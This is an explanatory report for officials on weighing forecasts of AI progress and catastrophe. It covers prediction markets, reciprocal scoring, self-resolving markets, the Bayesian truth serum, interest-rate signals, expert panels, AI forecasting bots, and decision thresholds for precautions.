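A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets*, a list of such questions, wrote that many of them "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". That is a fair description, though in an ordinary poll no respondent would count a hundred times as much as another.

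The scoring problem makes these numbers too low, and the wait for a payout makes market prices too high. Nobody has measured either effect on an extinction question, so an official can't correct for them.

### What an extinction forecast can still tell a reader

Like any poll, these questions can show how far people disagree. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* was 1.0%, but the mean was 13.2%. If the 70 forecasters were weighted equally, the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%.

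Small changes in the median are much less informative. The question, opened by will_aldred (2024) in July 2024, had a median of 1% that October, 2% a year later and 1% again in October 2026, while the number of forecasters grew from 70 to 142 to 168. New forecasters could have caused both changes without anyone revising their opinion.

Comparing related questions also shows how imprecise these figures are. In November 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question by jzima (2017) gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause before 2100. A month earlier, forecasters on will_aldred's question had given 2% for just the five years after general AI. Metaculus forecasters were almost certain that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, so the shorter period should fall well inside the longer one and carry no more risk. Rounding and different forecasters may explain the gap, but one figure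 is still twice the other. An official who multiplies such a percentage by eight billion lives should expect the result to be off by at least a factor of two.

### Questions people would survive to settle

For other catastrophe questions, survivors couldn't agree on the answer. One Metaculus question asks whether the transition to a world with far more intelligent AI will be "positive", meaning that "widely held moral ideals" guide the future. A trader on Manifold cited it as giving a 50% chance of a negative transition, but a negative transition could mean either a dictatorship or mass death. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* is similarly vague. Its 27 traders gave 42% to an "AI winter", a long slump in AI development, and 30% to a benevolent superintelligence. Experts in 2035 could easily disagree about why humanity had survived.

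Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is meant to avoid the extinction problem, but the way it resolves is vague. Its creator plans to ask experts in 2100, including any superintelligences, what probability people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe before 2075. One trader asked what would happen if the creator had died by then. Survivors may also well judge the danger smaller than it was because they escaped it. The price was 38%, with 17 traders.

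Forecasters have much better incentives on disasters that kill many people but leave most institutions working. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 413 people on Metaculus was a 35% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. The question covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* is specific to AI. Its price was 5%, but it had only seven traders.

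A question about a smaller disaster can't simply replace one about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher, commented on a Manifold market about such a disaster that in most cases where AI kills more than 5% of people, it kills everyone. Traders can collect only if AI kills hundreds of millions and Manifold still operates. If he is right, the market's price could be low even when the risk of extinction is high.

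Scrooge McDuck created markets on a range of smaller AI death tolls to see how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises. Deciding whether AI caused the deaths is difficult, though. A trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. Scrooge McDuck hadn't decided, and said it would depend partly on how far human error was to blame and how much the AI had contributed to the design.

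### Nearer events that would change the estimate

Another approach is to ask about events that would come before a catastrophe and make it more or less likely. It has three steps:

1. Choose an event that people will be able to check, such as a developer shutting down an AI system because it sought power.
2. Estimate the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.
3. Forecast the event, and move to the matching estimate once the result is known.

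Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* is a market on the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, given various earlier events. The market's probability is 45% if, before 2050, a developer shuts down an AI system for seeking power, and 13% if not. It is 13% if deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030, and 5% if not.

The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each pair, so the shutdown pair implies a risk of at least 13% and the revenue pair a risk of at most 13%. Both can be right only if no such shutdown will happen and revenue is certain to keep doubling. The contradiction isn't surprising, since only two people had traded. An official can use the same check on more serious estimates.

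This method gives forecasters an ordinary incentive to predict accurately whether the warning sign, a shutdown, will happen. The 45% estimate linking that sign to a catastrophe is still opinion without such an incentive behind it, because nobody could collect on a bet about the catastrophe.

Multiplying several forecasts together can also give a false sense of precision. The creator of Manifold's market on extinction before 2030 multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of general AI to the death of the last survivors, and got 3.6%. Metaculus' direct forecast for extinction by 2100 was then 1.4%, less than half as high even though it covered a far longer period. The creator warned that the five forecasts didn't fit together exactly and that treating them as independent probably made the answer too low.

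Some markets on nearer events mainly measure opinion. One of Kendiukhov's markets is about whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. It would be easy to settle, but traders in it are forecasting what Yudkowsky will say.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe it this way:

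1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone for a forecast.
3. Pay each person according to how close they came to the median of the other group.

If everyone expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, they can best predict its median by doing the same. But other strategies also work. In the researchers' example, three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or all say zero without doing any. The researchers show that one person known to do careful work can keep the group from settling on zero, provided that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same result.

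That condition is hard to meet for AI. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament still disagreed widely after months of discussion. In Karger and colleagues' model, someone who believes the risk is 25% but expects the other group's median to be 1% reports a weighted average of the two. If they care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they report 7%. A bigger prize would move their answer closer to 1%.

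Karger and colleagues reported in 2025 that the participants in that tournament who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, so reciprocal scoring would have lost them prizes even if they were right about AI.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June. They offered $100 each to the five most accurate people in one group. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had a random draw. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy:

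| How people could win | Median score for central forecasts | Median score for the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts (*p* = 0.40) and somewhat worse on the full range (*p* = 0.03). It clearly beat having no incentive.

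The experiment was an easier test than a question about extinction would be, partly because its answers arrived within a month. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy prizes, so people who tried to match them were aiming at a group with a direct reason to find the truth. Neither group would have such a reason on an extinction question.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses. Friends in opposite groups could coordinate their answers, and people might ignore private information that the other group lacks. They suggest large teams as a remedy for the second. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a large team wouldn't help with an unpublished incident at an AI laboratory, which almost nobody outside could find.

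A more modest use is to identify good forecasters early. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to separate skill from luck, and suggests that scores based on other people's forecasts could speed this up. Organizers could later check those scores against real outcomes, which they can't do for questions about extinction.

### Markets that settle themselves

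In reciprocal scoring, the two groups don't see each other's forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market where people forecast one after another and can see everything that came before:

1. Each person makes one forecast.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. At 2%, it would last for 50 forecasts on average.
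3. The last person's forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the previous forecast toward it and lose money if they moved it away.
4. The last few people get a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster.

If the previous forecast was *p*, a new forecast is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

*r* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

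Suppose someone raises the forecast of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 5%. They earn 0.026 if the final forecast is 6% and lose 0.012 if it is 2%. The payoff formula does not include the actual chance of a catastrophe. It rewards agreement with someone who has seen more information, in the hope that this person will be closer to the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If people just repeat the previous forecast, they earn nothing, which is an improvement on schemes that pay people for giving the same uninformative answer.

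The proof requires everyone to start with the same odds, reason perfectly from their own evidence, and have evidence that is independent given the true outcome. Forecasters who have read the same essays on AI risk don't have independent evidence, and the worried and unworried clearly don't start with the same odds. The rule that each person forecasts only once would also be hard to enforce on Manifold, where people trade repeatedly and could open second accounts.

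Srinivasan and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they report that earlier tests of related methods were limited and gave mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organizers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The prices were right about 75% of the time. But the traders thought they were in a normal market, so this doesn't show that people would forecast well if they knew only the final price mattered. The survey compares an ordinary market run that way to a bubble, because nothing outside the market would determine a share's value.

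### The Bayesian truth serum and other peer prediction

Peer prediction methods pay people by comparing their answers with those of others. The simplest version rewards matching answers, which encourages people to say whatever everyone already knows.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose an organizer asks a large group whether the chance of AI causing extinction this century is above 5%:

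1. Each person answers yes or no and predicts what share of the group will say yes.
2. The organizer compares the actual share with the typical prediction. If 30% say yes and people typically predicted 20%, yes was surprisingly common.
3. Those who said yes earn ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said no lose about 0.13. Everyone also earns something for predicting the shares well.

Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted can encourage honesty, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried person usually expects more people to be worried than an unworried person does, and so expects the group to underestimate how many are. People in the minority can therefore score higher than those in the majority, which is difficult under reciprocal scoring.

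Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. But honest answers can still be wrong, and if everyone sincerely believes the same bad argument, the method rewards them for reporting it. It also needs a large group with similar starting assumptions. Many later peer-prediction methods discourage empty answers by comparing people across many similar tasks, but human extinction would be a single event, so there aren't many similar ones to ask about.

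An official could still use the truth serum to find out whether staff or outside experts are hiding their views on AI risk, but not whether those views are right.

### Interest rates

Like Dana's loan, interest rates avoid the payout problem because people can act on a belief in extinction while they are alive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them much richer. If many people save less and borrow more, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise.

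In the simplest models,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + annual chance of extinction,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, half a percentage point of extra growth raises the rate by as much as a 1% annual chance of extinction. A rise in rates can't show which of the two investors expect.

In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong about it. The argument is stronger for growth than for extinction. They define a good outcome as growth above 30% a year, which would raise rates enormously if investors expected it. But a 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is only about 0.35% a year. It would add about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year rate, a change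 that ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily hide.

Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bond yields around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus' forecast for general AI moved earlier. In the simplest model, yields should instead have risen if news of AI progress made investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of extinction.

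Taken literally, the model implies that each release reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual chance of at least 2.9%. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, such as that AI may enrich people who save much of their income, or that it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

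*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found the opposite pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release. The combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

Economic theory doesn't settle which way interest rates would move either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which expecting transformative AI raises rates. In a later paper by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), rates fall to near zero even as growth jumps from 2% to 11%.

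Interest rates do reward savers for acting on their beliefs, even if nobody else agrees. But bond traders can also profit by guessing what other traders will do next week, and most savers have probably never estimated the chance of extinction. If bond traders seem calm about AI, that doesn't support Metaculus' 1% estimate. A 1% risk spread over 30 years would raise the interest rate by about 0.03 percentage points, and even a risk ten times as large would be hard to detect.

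## Combining a platform's forecast with other evidence

Besides a platform's forecast, an official may have other evidence, such as bond yields, expert surveys, trend lines, forecasts by AI systems and the public estimates of well-known researchers. These sources seldom agree. To combine them into one estimate, the official has to correct each for known biases, then decide how much weight to give it.

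### Why correcting and weighting are separate steps

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast deserves no weight if it adds nothing to what an official already knows. Ana's forecasts for the five state AI bills were perfectly calibrated, but an official who knew the base rate would have learned nothing from them. Suppose another forecaster, Dev, gives 90% to bills that pass and 40% to bills that fail. Dev is badly calibrated, but an official who had seen this pattern over many bills could treat his 40% as almost a "no", and would find his forecasts far more useful than Ana's.

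Few corrections are safe to apply to AI forecasts. The most defensible one adjusts for the resolution rules. In one case, a 40% chance of a YES ruling implied a 47% chance that AGI would arrive. Correcting for the crowd's usual errors is riskier, because those errors vary. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the gap between prices and outcomes depended on the subject, the time left, the combination of the two and the size of the trade, which together explained 87% of the variation. A correction that works for elections a month away may therefore make an AI forecast worse.

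An official who suspects that a forecast is biased but can't measure the bias should leave the forecast unchanged and give it less weight. If all the sources seem biased in the same direction, it is better to combine them first and correct the result once. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) points out that correcting each forecast separately requires estimating more quantities, which creates more chances for error.

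### The weighting formula

A rise of one percentage point doubles a 1% risk but hardly changes a 50% risk. Log-odds reflect this difference better than percentages do. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, −0.85 at 30% and −2.20 at 10%.

Let *s*₁ be the typical error of the platform's forecast, *s*₂ the typical error of another source, and *r* the correlation between their errors. An error here is the distance, in log-odds, from the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. The platform's best weight is

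*w* = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂),

and the combined forecast, in log-odds, is *w* × platform + (1 − *w*) × other source.

The economists Bates and Granger published this method in 1969. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the method assumes neither forecast is biased, so any bias has to be corrected before the forecasts are combined.

Suppose a platform gives an AI incident a 30% chance, with an error of 1.2 in log-odds, and an expert panel gives it 10%, with an error of 1.0. If the best-informed probability were 20%, an error of 1.0 would usually put the panel's forecast between about 8% and 40%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such errors for AI questions.

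| Correlation between errors | Platform's weight | Combined forecast | Error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 16% | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 14% | 0.96 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 10% | 1.00 |

If the platform's and the panel's errors are uncorrelated, adding the platform's forecast cuts the panel's error by almost a quarter. At a correlation of 0.6, which is plausible for people who read the same news about AI, it cuts the error by only 4%. The platform's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals *s*₂ / *s*₁, here 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.83, because the panel's forecast then already contains everything useful in the platform's.

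When the correlation between the two sources' errors is above 0.83, the platform's weight turns negative. At 0.9 it is −0.29 and the combined forecast is 7%, lower than either source. If the two sources make nearly the same mistakes and the platform's are larger, its higher forecast suggests that both are too high. A negative weight is too unreliable to use in practice, because it requires knowing the errors and the correlation very precisely. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) recommends keeping weights between 0 and 1, which introduces a small bias but makes the result much more stable.

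### Why a plain average is hard to beat

The formula gives the best weight only if its inputs are right, and they are usually guesses. Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts do better than elaborate weighting. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews explanations for this finding. An estimated weight can be further from the true best weight than an equal split is, and even the best weight often improves the forecast too little to make up for errors in estimating it.

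In the illustrative example, using the best weight instead of an equal split reduces the error only slightly. At a correlation of 0.6, the error is 0.96 with the best weight and 0.985 with an equal split. If the official's guess at the weight is typically off by more than 0.22, the equal split does better. An equal split would put the probability of the incident at 18% instead of 14%, and few decisions depend on that difference.

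A plain average can also make the forecast worse. In this example, it beats the panel alone only if the correlation is below 0.65. Averaging is a sensible default when the sources are of similar quality and rely on somewhat different evidence, but not when one source is weak and the stronger one already reflects it.

The formula also shows how far apart the two forecasts should typically be if its inputs are right. This is the square root of its denominator, which is 1.0 in log-odds at a correlation of 0.6. The gap between 30% and 10% is 1.35, so it isn't surprising. A gap of 3 would suggest that one source was much worse than assumed or that the two forecasts were for different questions, and the official should find out which before averaging them.

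### When the answer lies outside both forecasts

An average always falls between the forecasts that go into it, so it is wrong when the sources have separate evidence pointing the same way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads next time at two-thirds. Two-thirds is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and the right answer is three-quarters.

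Extremizing means pushing a combined forecast beyond the average of its inputs, away from the base rate. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that the right amount of extremizing grows as the overlap in evidence shrinks. Most public AI forecasts draw on largely the same model releases and test scores, so averaging is appropriate. An official might reasonably go above the average if a platform gave a cyber incident a 30% chance, against a base rate of 10%, and a confidential report from a laboratory independently supported a similar figure.

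### Expert panels and superforecasters

LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, is the best alternative to a platform on many AI questions because it surveys specialists and publishes their reasons. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about an AI system, on sale to the public, that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2039.

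Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. In late October, Metaculus' range for general AI implied about a 75% chance of arrival by October 2036. In log-odds, 75% and 20% are 2.5 apart, even though the panel's figure allows almost three more years. Averaging them would hide a disagreement that the official needs to understand. Definitions explain part of the disagreement, since Metaculus requires a robot that can build a model car but doesn't require AI to beat professionals in every office job. Timing also explains part of it, because the panel answered before AI's results in mathematics that autumn.

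Superforecasters on the panel gave almost the same answers, 80% and a median of 2047, so they add little as a separate source on this question. An official can hire a group of superforecasters for questions no survey has covered. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, this costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Their record on AI progress is poor for that price. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

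The panel's forecasts of disasters give an official more information than Metaculus' 1% for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. For an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies about a one-in-three chance by that year.

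The panel's questions need the same checks as a platform's. LEAP also reported a 23% likelihood for its "rapid" scenario, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030. If every expert expected 23% of the panel to choose it, the survey would report 23%, even if no expert thought there was any chance that most of the panel would choose it.

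### Trend lines and cash markets

A trend line is free and takes minutes to draw, and it beat most participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament. Its weakness is that progress on a test may not carry over to the real world. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's time horizons for software tasks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times the length of the tasks OpenAI's models handled in its own research and 41 times Google's figure.

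An official should therefore trust a trend line most when the question is about the benchmark itself. Someone forecasting job losses or an AI-run cyberattack also needs to estimate how far AI's performance outside the test lags behind its performance on it. People also disagree about when the trend starts. Todd says some of his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress because, in early 2025, he assumed a rate midway between an older trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024.

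Cash markets rarely help, because hardly any of them cover AI risk. Asterisk describes Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model, which settle by a public vote on the site Arena rather than by measured performance. Even a perfect forecast of that vote would not help with safety policy.

### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have become serious rivals to the platforms within about a year. Most of the best ones are ordinary language models inside a program that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines the answers from several attempts. They can answer the official's exact question within minutes, while a platform may host only a loosely related one.

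*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best model of the time was roughly level with human crowds but well behind experts. The gap with experts has almost closed since. Metaculus runs tournaments in which its paid professionals and competing bots answer the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. The scores below compare a team of the top bots with ten professionals, where zero would be a tie.

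| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places on a leaderboard that included both people and bots. Combining more forecasts doesn't always improve the result. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker ones dragged down the best ten.

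Results on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, are similar. In July 2026, a system from the company Cassi became the first from any AI company to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. The institute considers this evidence that the system is tied with the superforecasters rather than ahead of them.

That result poses a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion on a platform's forecast. In the tournament version of ForecastBench, entrants see the platform's own forecast before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the platform's price on the day forecasts were due. Entrants were at a disadvantage in that comparison because the price they saw was ten days older. But three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard also failed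 to beat the older price, so they would have scored at least as well by copying it.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could improve on the market price. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entrants tested, though Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because others had singled them out beforehand.

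Some AI developers claim much more. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is true, such a system may not help an official who needs an answer to one particular question, because a trader can choose the few markets where the price looks wrong.

Three limits matter for AI policy:

- **Short horizons.** The questions in Lu's study resolved after 38 days on average, and Metaculus' tournaments last a few months. A tie with experts over such periods is no evidence about 2036.
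- **AI progress.** Alexander notes that AI forecasters have underestimated AI as badly as people have.
- **Conditional questions.** Officials often want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on questions of this kind about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It is now building a better test.

### Individual forecasters

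Briefings often quote a well-known researcher's date for AGI. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040 and gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029.

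These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a minimal AGI could arrive many years before machines do all human work. They are most useful for the reasoning behind them, which a median doesn't include. Each number is one person's opinion, and Legg's employer is trying to build AGI.

A good forecasting record is a reason to listen to someone, but people usually become known for their forecasts after one has come true. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw, in July 2025, AI's success on famous mathematics problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy". At the time, an official would have had little basis for choosing between Schmidt and Marcus.

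A forecaster's success on one subject may not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the forecasts Daniel Kokotajlo made in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote before *AI 2027*. The technical forecasts held up well, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo expects politics and economics to shape AI more from now on, which would make the best technical forecasters a less reliable guide.

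### When five numbers are one opinion

An official with five similar forecasts may feel confident, but the sources often copy one another or share their evidence:

- AI systems read the platforms. Among the top 30 entries on ForecastBench, one anonymous system gave an answer within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. That doesn't prove it copied, but it does mean that its forecasts added little.
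- Superforecasters read them too. One explained a ForecastBench answer by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."
- Some individuals are also panelists. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, so a briefing that cites both Todd and LEAP counts one person twice.
- Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the same METR chart. If Naam is right that it overstates what AI can do in real work, they could all be too early together.

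Five equally good sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent sources, according to the earlier formula for shared mistakes.

A simple way to avoid double-counting evidence is to group the sources by the evidence they use, average within each group, and then average the groups. Suppose Manifold's price is 30%, an AI system that saw that price gives 28%, and an expert panel gives 10%. Averaging all three in log-odds gives 21%. Treating Manifold and the AI system as one source gives 18%.

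An official can also ask an AI system for a forecast without showing it the platform's forecast or letting it search for that forecast. The answer will be more independent but may be much less accurate. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the platform's forecast. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and repeating the platform's forecast would have scored 70.9. These models lack the tools of the specialized systems, so a good commercial system should lose less accuracy when it can't see the platform's forecast.

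### The case for more weight, and for none

The best argument for relying more on a platform is that its forecasts are current. Metaculus' median date for general AI moved more than two years earlier between March and December 2026, as its forecasters reacted to new models. LEAP's AGI figures had not changed since May, so an official who relied mostly on them in December would be using a forecast that predates GPT-6. The alternatives also have no better record on distant AI questions, and equal weights are hard to improve on when nobody knows which source is best.

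The argument for giving a platform no weight is that it may add nothing to the evidence the official already has. Metaculus' forecasts on AI questions were little better than saying 50% when made six months before the answer was known, and a Manifold price may only repeat a Metaculus median. If a well-informed source has already taken the platform's number into account, counting it again pulls the estimate toward a weaker forecast.

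That argument is convincing for thin markets and for questions about extinction. It is weaker for ordinary questions about the next few months, where the crowd reacts quickly and the AI systems that might replace it still depend heavily on its prices.

The weights below are based on judgment. They start from an equal split among groups of sources with reasonably separate evidence, then are adjusted for the quality of the platform's forecast. They apply to a question that has passed the earlier checks on wording and depth, and a market that fails them should get no weight.

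| Type of question | Platform's weight | What should get the rest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise event within about six months | 50% | A trend line or an AI forecast made without seeing the platform's number | Forecasters get their reward soon, and no rival is clearly better |
| Precise event one to five years away | 30% | Expert panel and trend line | The crowd's record on AI is very thin at this range, and market prices suffer from the long wait |
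| Date of AGI | 20% | Expert panel, trend line adjusted for real-world work, and individuals' arguments | The platform is current, but its criteria may not fit the decision and nobody has a scored record |
| Catastrophe or extinction | 0–10% | Expert panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress, and analysis of how the harm could happen | Accuracy earns no reward, so the forecast is only an opinion poll |

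To estimate when AGI will arrive, the official should convert each source into a probability that AGI arrives by the deadline that matters, then combine those probabilities. Averaging the dates would ignore the chance that AGI arrives much earlier, or never.

Platforms deserve low weight on catastrophe questions, but no panel has a track record on human extinction either, so the official should carry forward a range instead of a single figure. Platforms can still help indirectly, by forecasting how fast AI will advance. Suppose the official gives rapid progress by 2030 a 25% chance and treats every other outcome as slow progress. The panel's figures then imply about a 4% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If a platform's forecasts led the official to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the implied risk would rise to 6%.

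The exact weight often matters less than people expect. Suppose a platform's forecast is 30% and an estimate from all other evidence is 10%. Averaging them in log odds gives 13% if the platform gets a weight of 20%, and 18% if it gets 50%. An official who would make the same decision at both figures doesn't need a more exact weight. If the decision would change, finding out why the sources disagree will help more than refining the weight.

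## Using the forecast in a government or company decision

Once officials have a combined estimate, they need to know how high it must be before a precaution is worth paying for. A simple rule is to act when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would avert, exceeds the precaution's cost. The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore

threshold = cost of the precaution / (loss if the harm happens × share of that loss the precaution would prevent).

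Suppose an AI-run cyberattack would do $1 billion in damage and a safeguard against it costs $40 million. If the safeguard would prevent 80% of the damage, it is worth its cost when the probability of an attack is above 5%. If it would prevent only 20%, the probability has to be above 20%. An official who is unsure how well the safeguard works may learn more from testing it than from a better forecast of the attack.

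The threshold also depends on who pays for the damage. If a company would pay for only a tenth of it, and customers and the public would bear the rest, the company's threshold for adopting a safeguard is 50% when a government's should be 5%. The two could therefore accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to adopt the safeguard. A government that wants the company to act at a lower probability has to change what the company would pay, for instance by making it liable for the damage.

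Human extinction would be so great a loss that the probability needed to justify a precaution can be lower than any published forecast. In that case, forecasts of 1% and 10% support the same decision, and the remaining questions are whether the precaution would reduce the risk at all and what harm it might do.

### Whether the platform's weight changes the choice

In the example from the end of the last section, a platform puts an AI incident at 30% and all the other evidence puts it at 10%. The weight the platform needs before acting is worthwhile depends on the threshold:

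| Threshold for acting | Platform's weight needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 5% | None, because both estimates are above the threshold |
| 12% | 0.15 |
| 15% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 35% | No weight is enough |

At a threshold of 5%, the official should act whatever weight the platform gets. At 20%, the official shouldn't act, because acting would require giving the platform more weight than it deserves on any type of AI question. The choice between a weight of 0.2 and 0.5 affects the decision only if the threshold is between about 12% and 18%, so the official should work out the threshold before debating the weight.

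If the choice does depend on which source is right, the same arithmetic shows how much to spend on finding out. The safeguard costs $40 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, so buying it gains $20 million on average if the true risk is 30% and loses $20 million if it is 10%. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that the platform is right shouldn't buy it yet, but should be willing to spend up to $6 million (30% of $20 million) to learn for certain which estimate is right. Few studies would settle the matter completely, so the sensible budget is smaller.

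### What governments have done with crowd forecasts

In 2003, the American government came within months of opening the Policy Analysis Market, a public market on security questions. It was funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for experimental research for the Pentagon. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, recalls in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that traders would have bet real money, but no more than a few tens of dollars.

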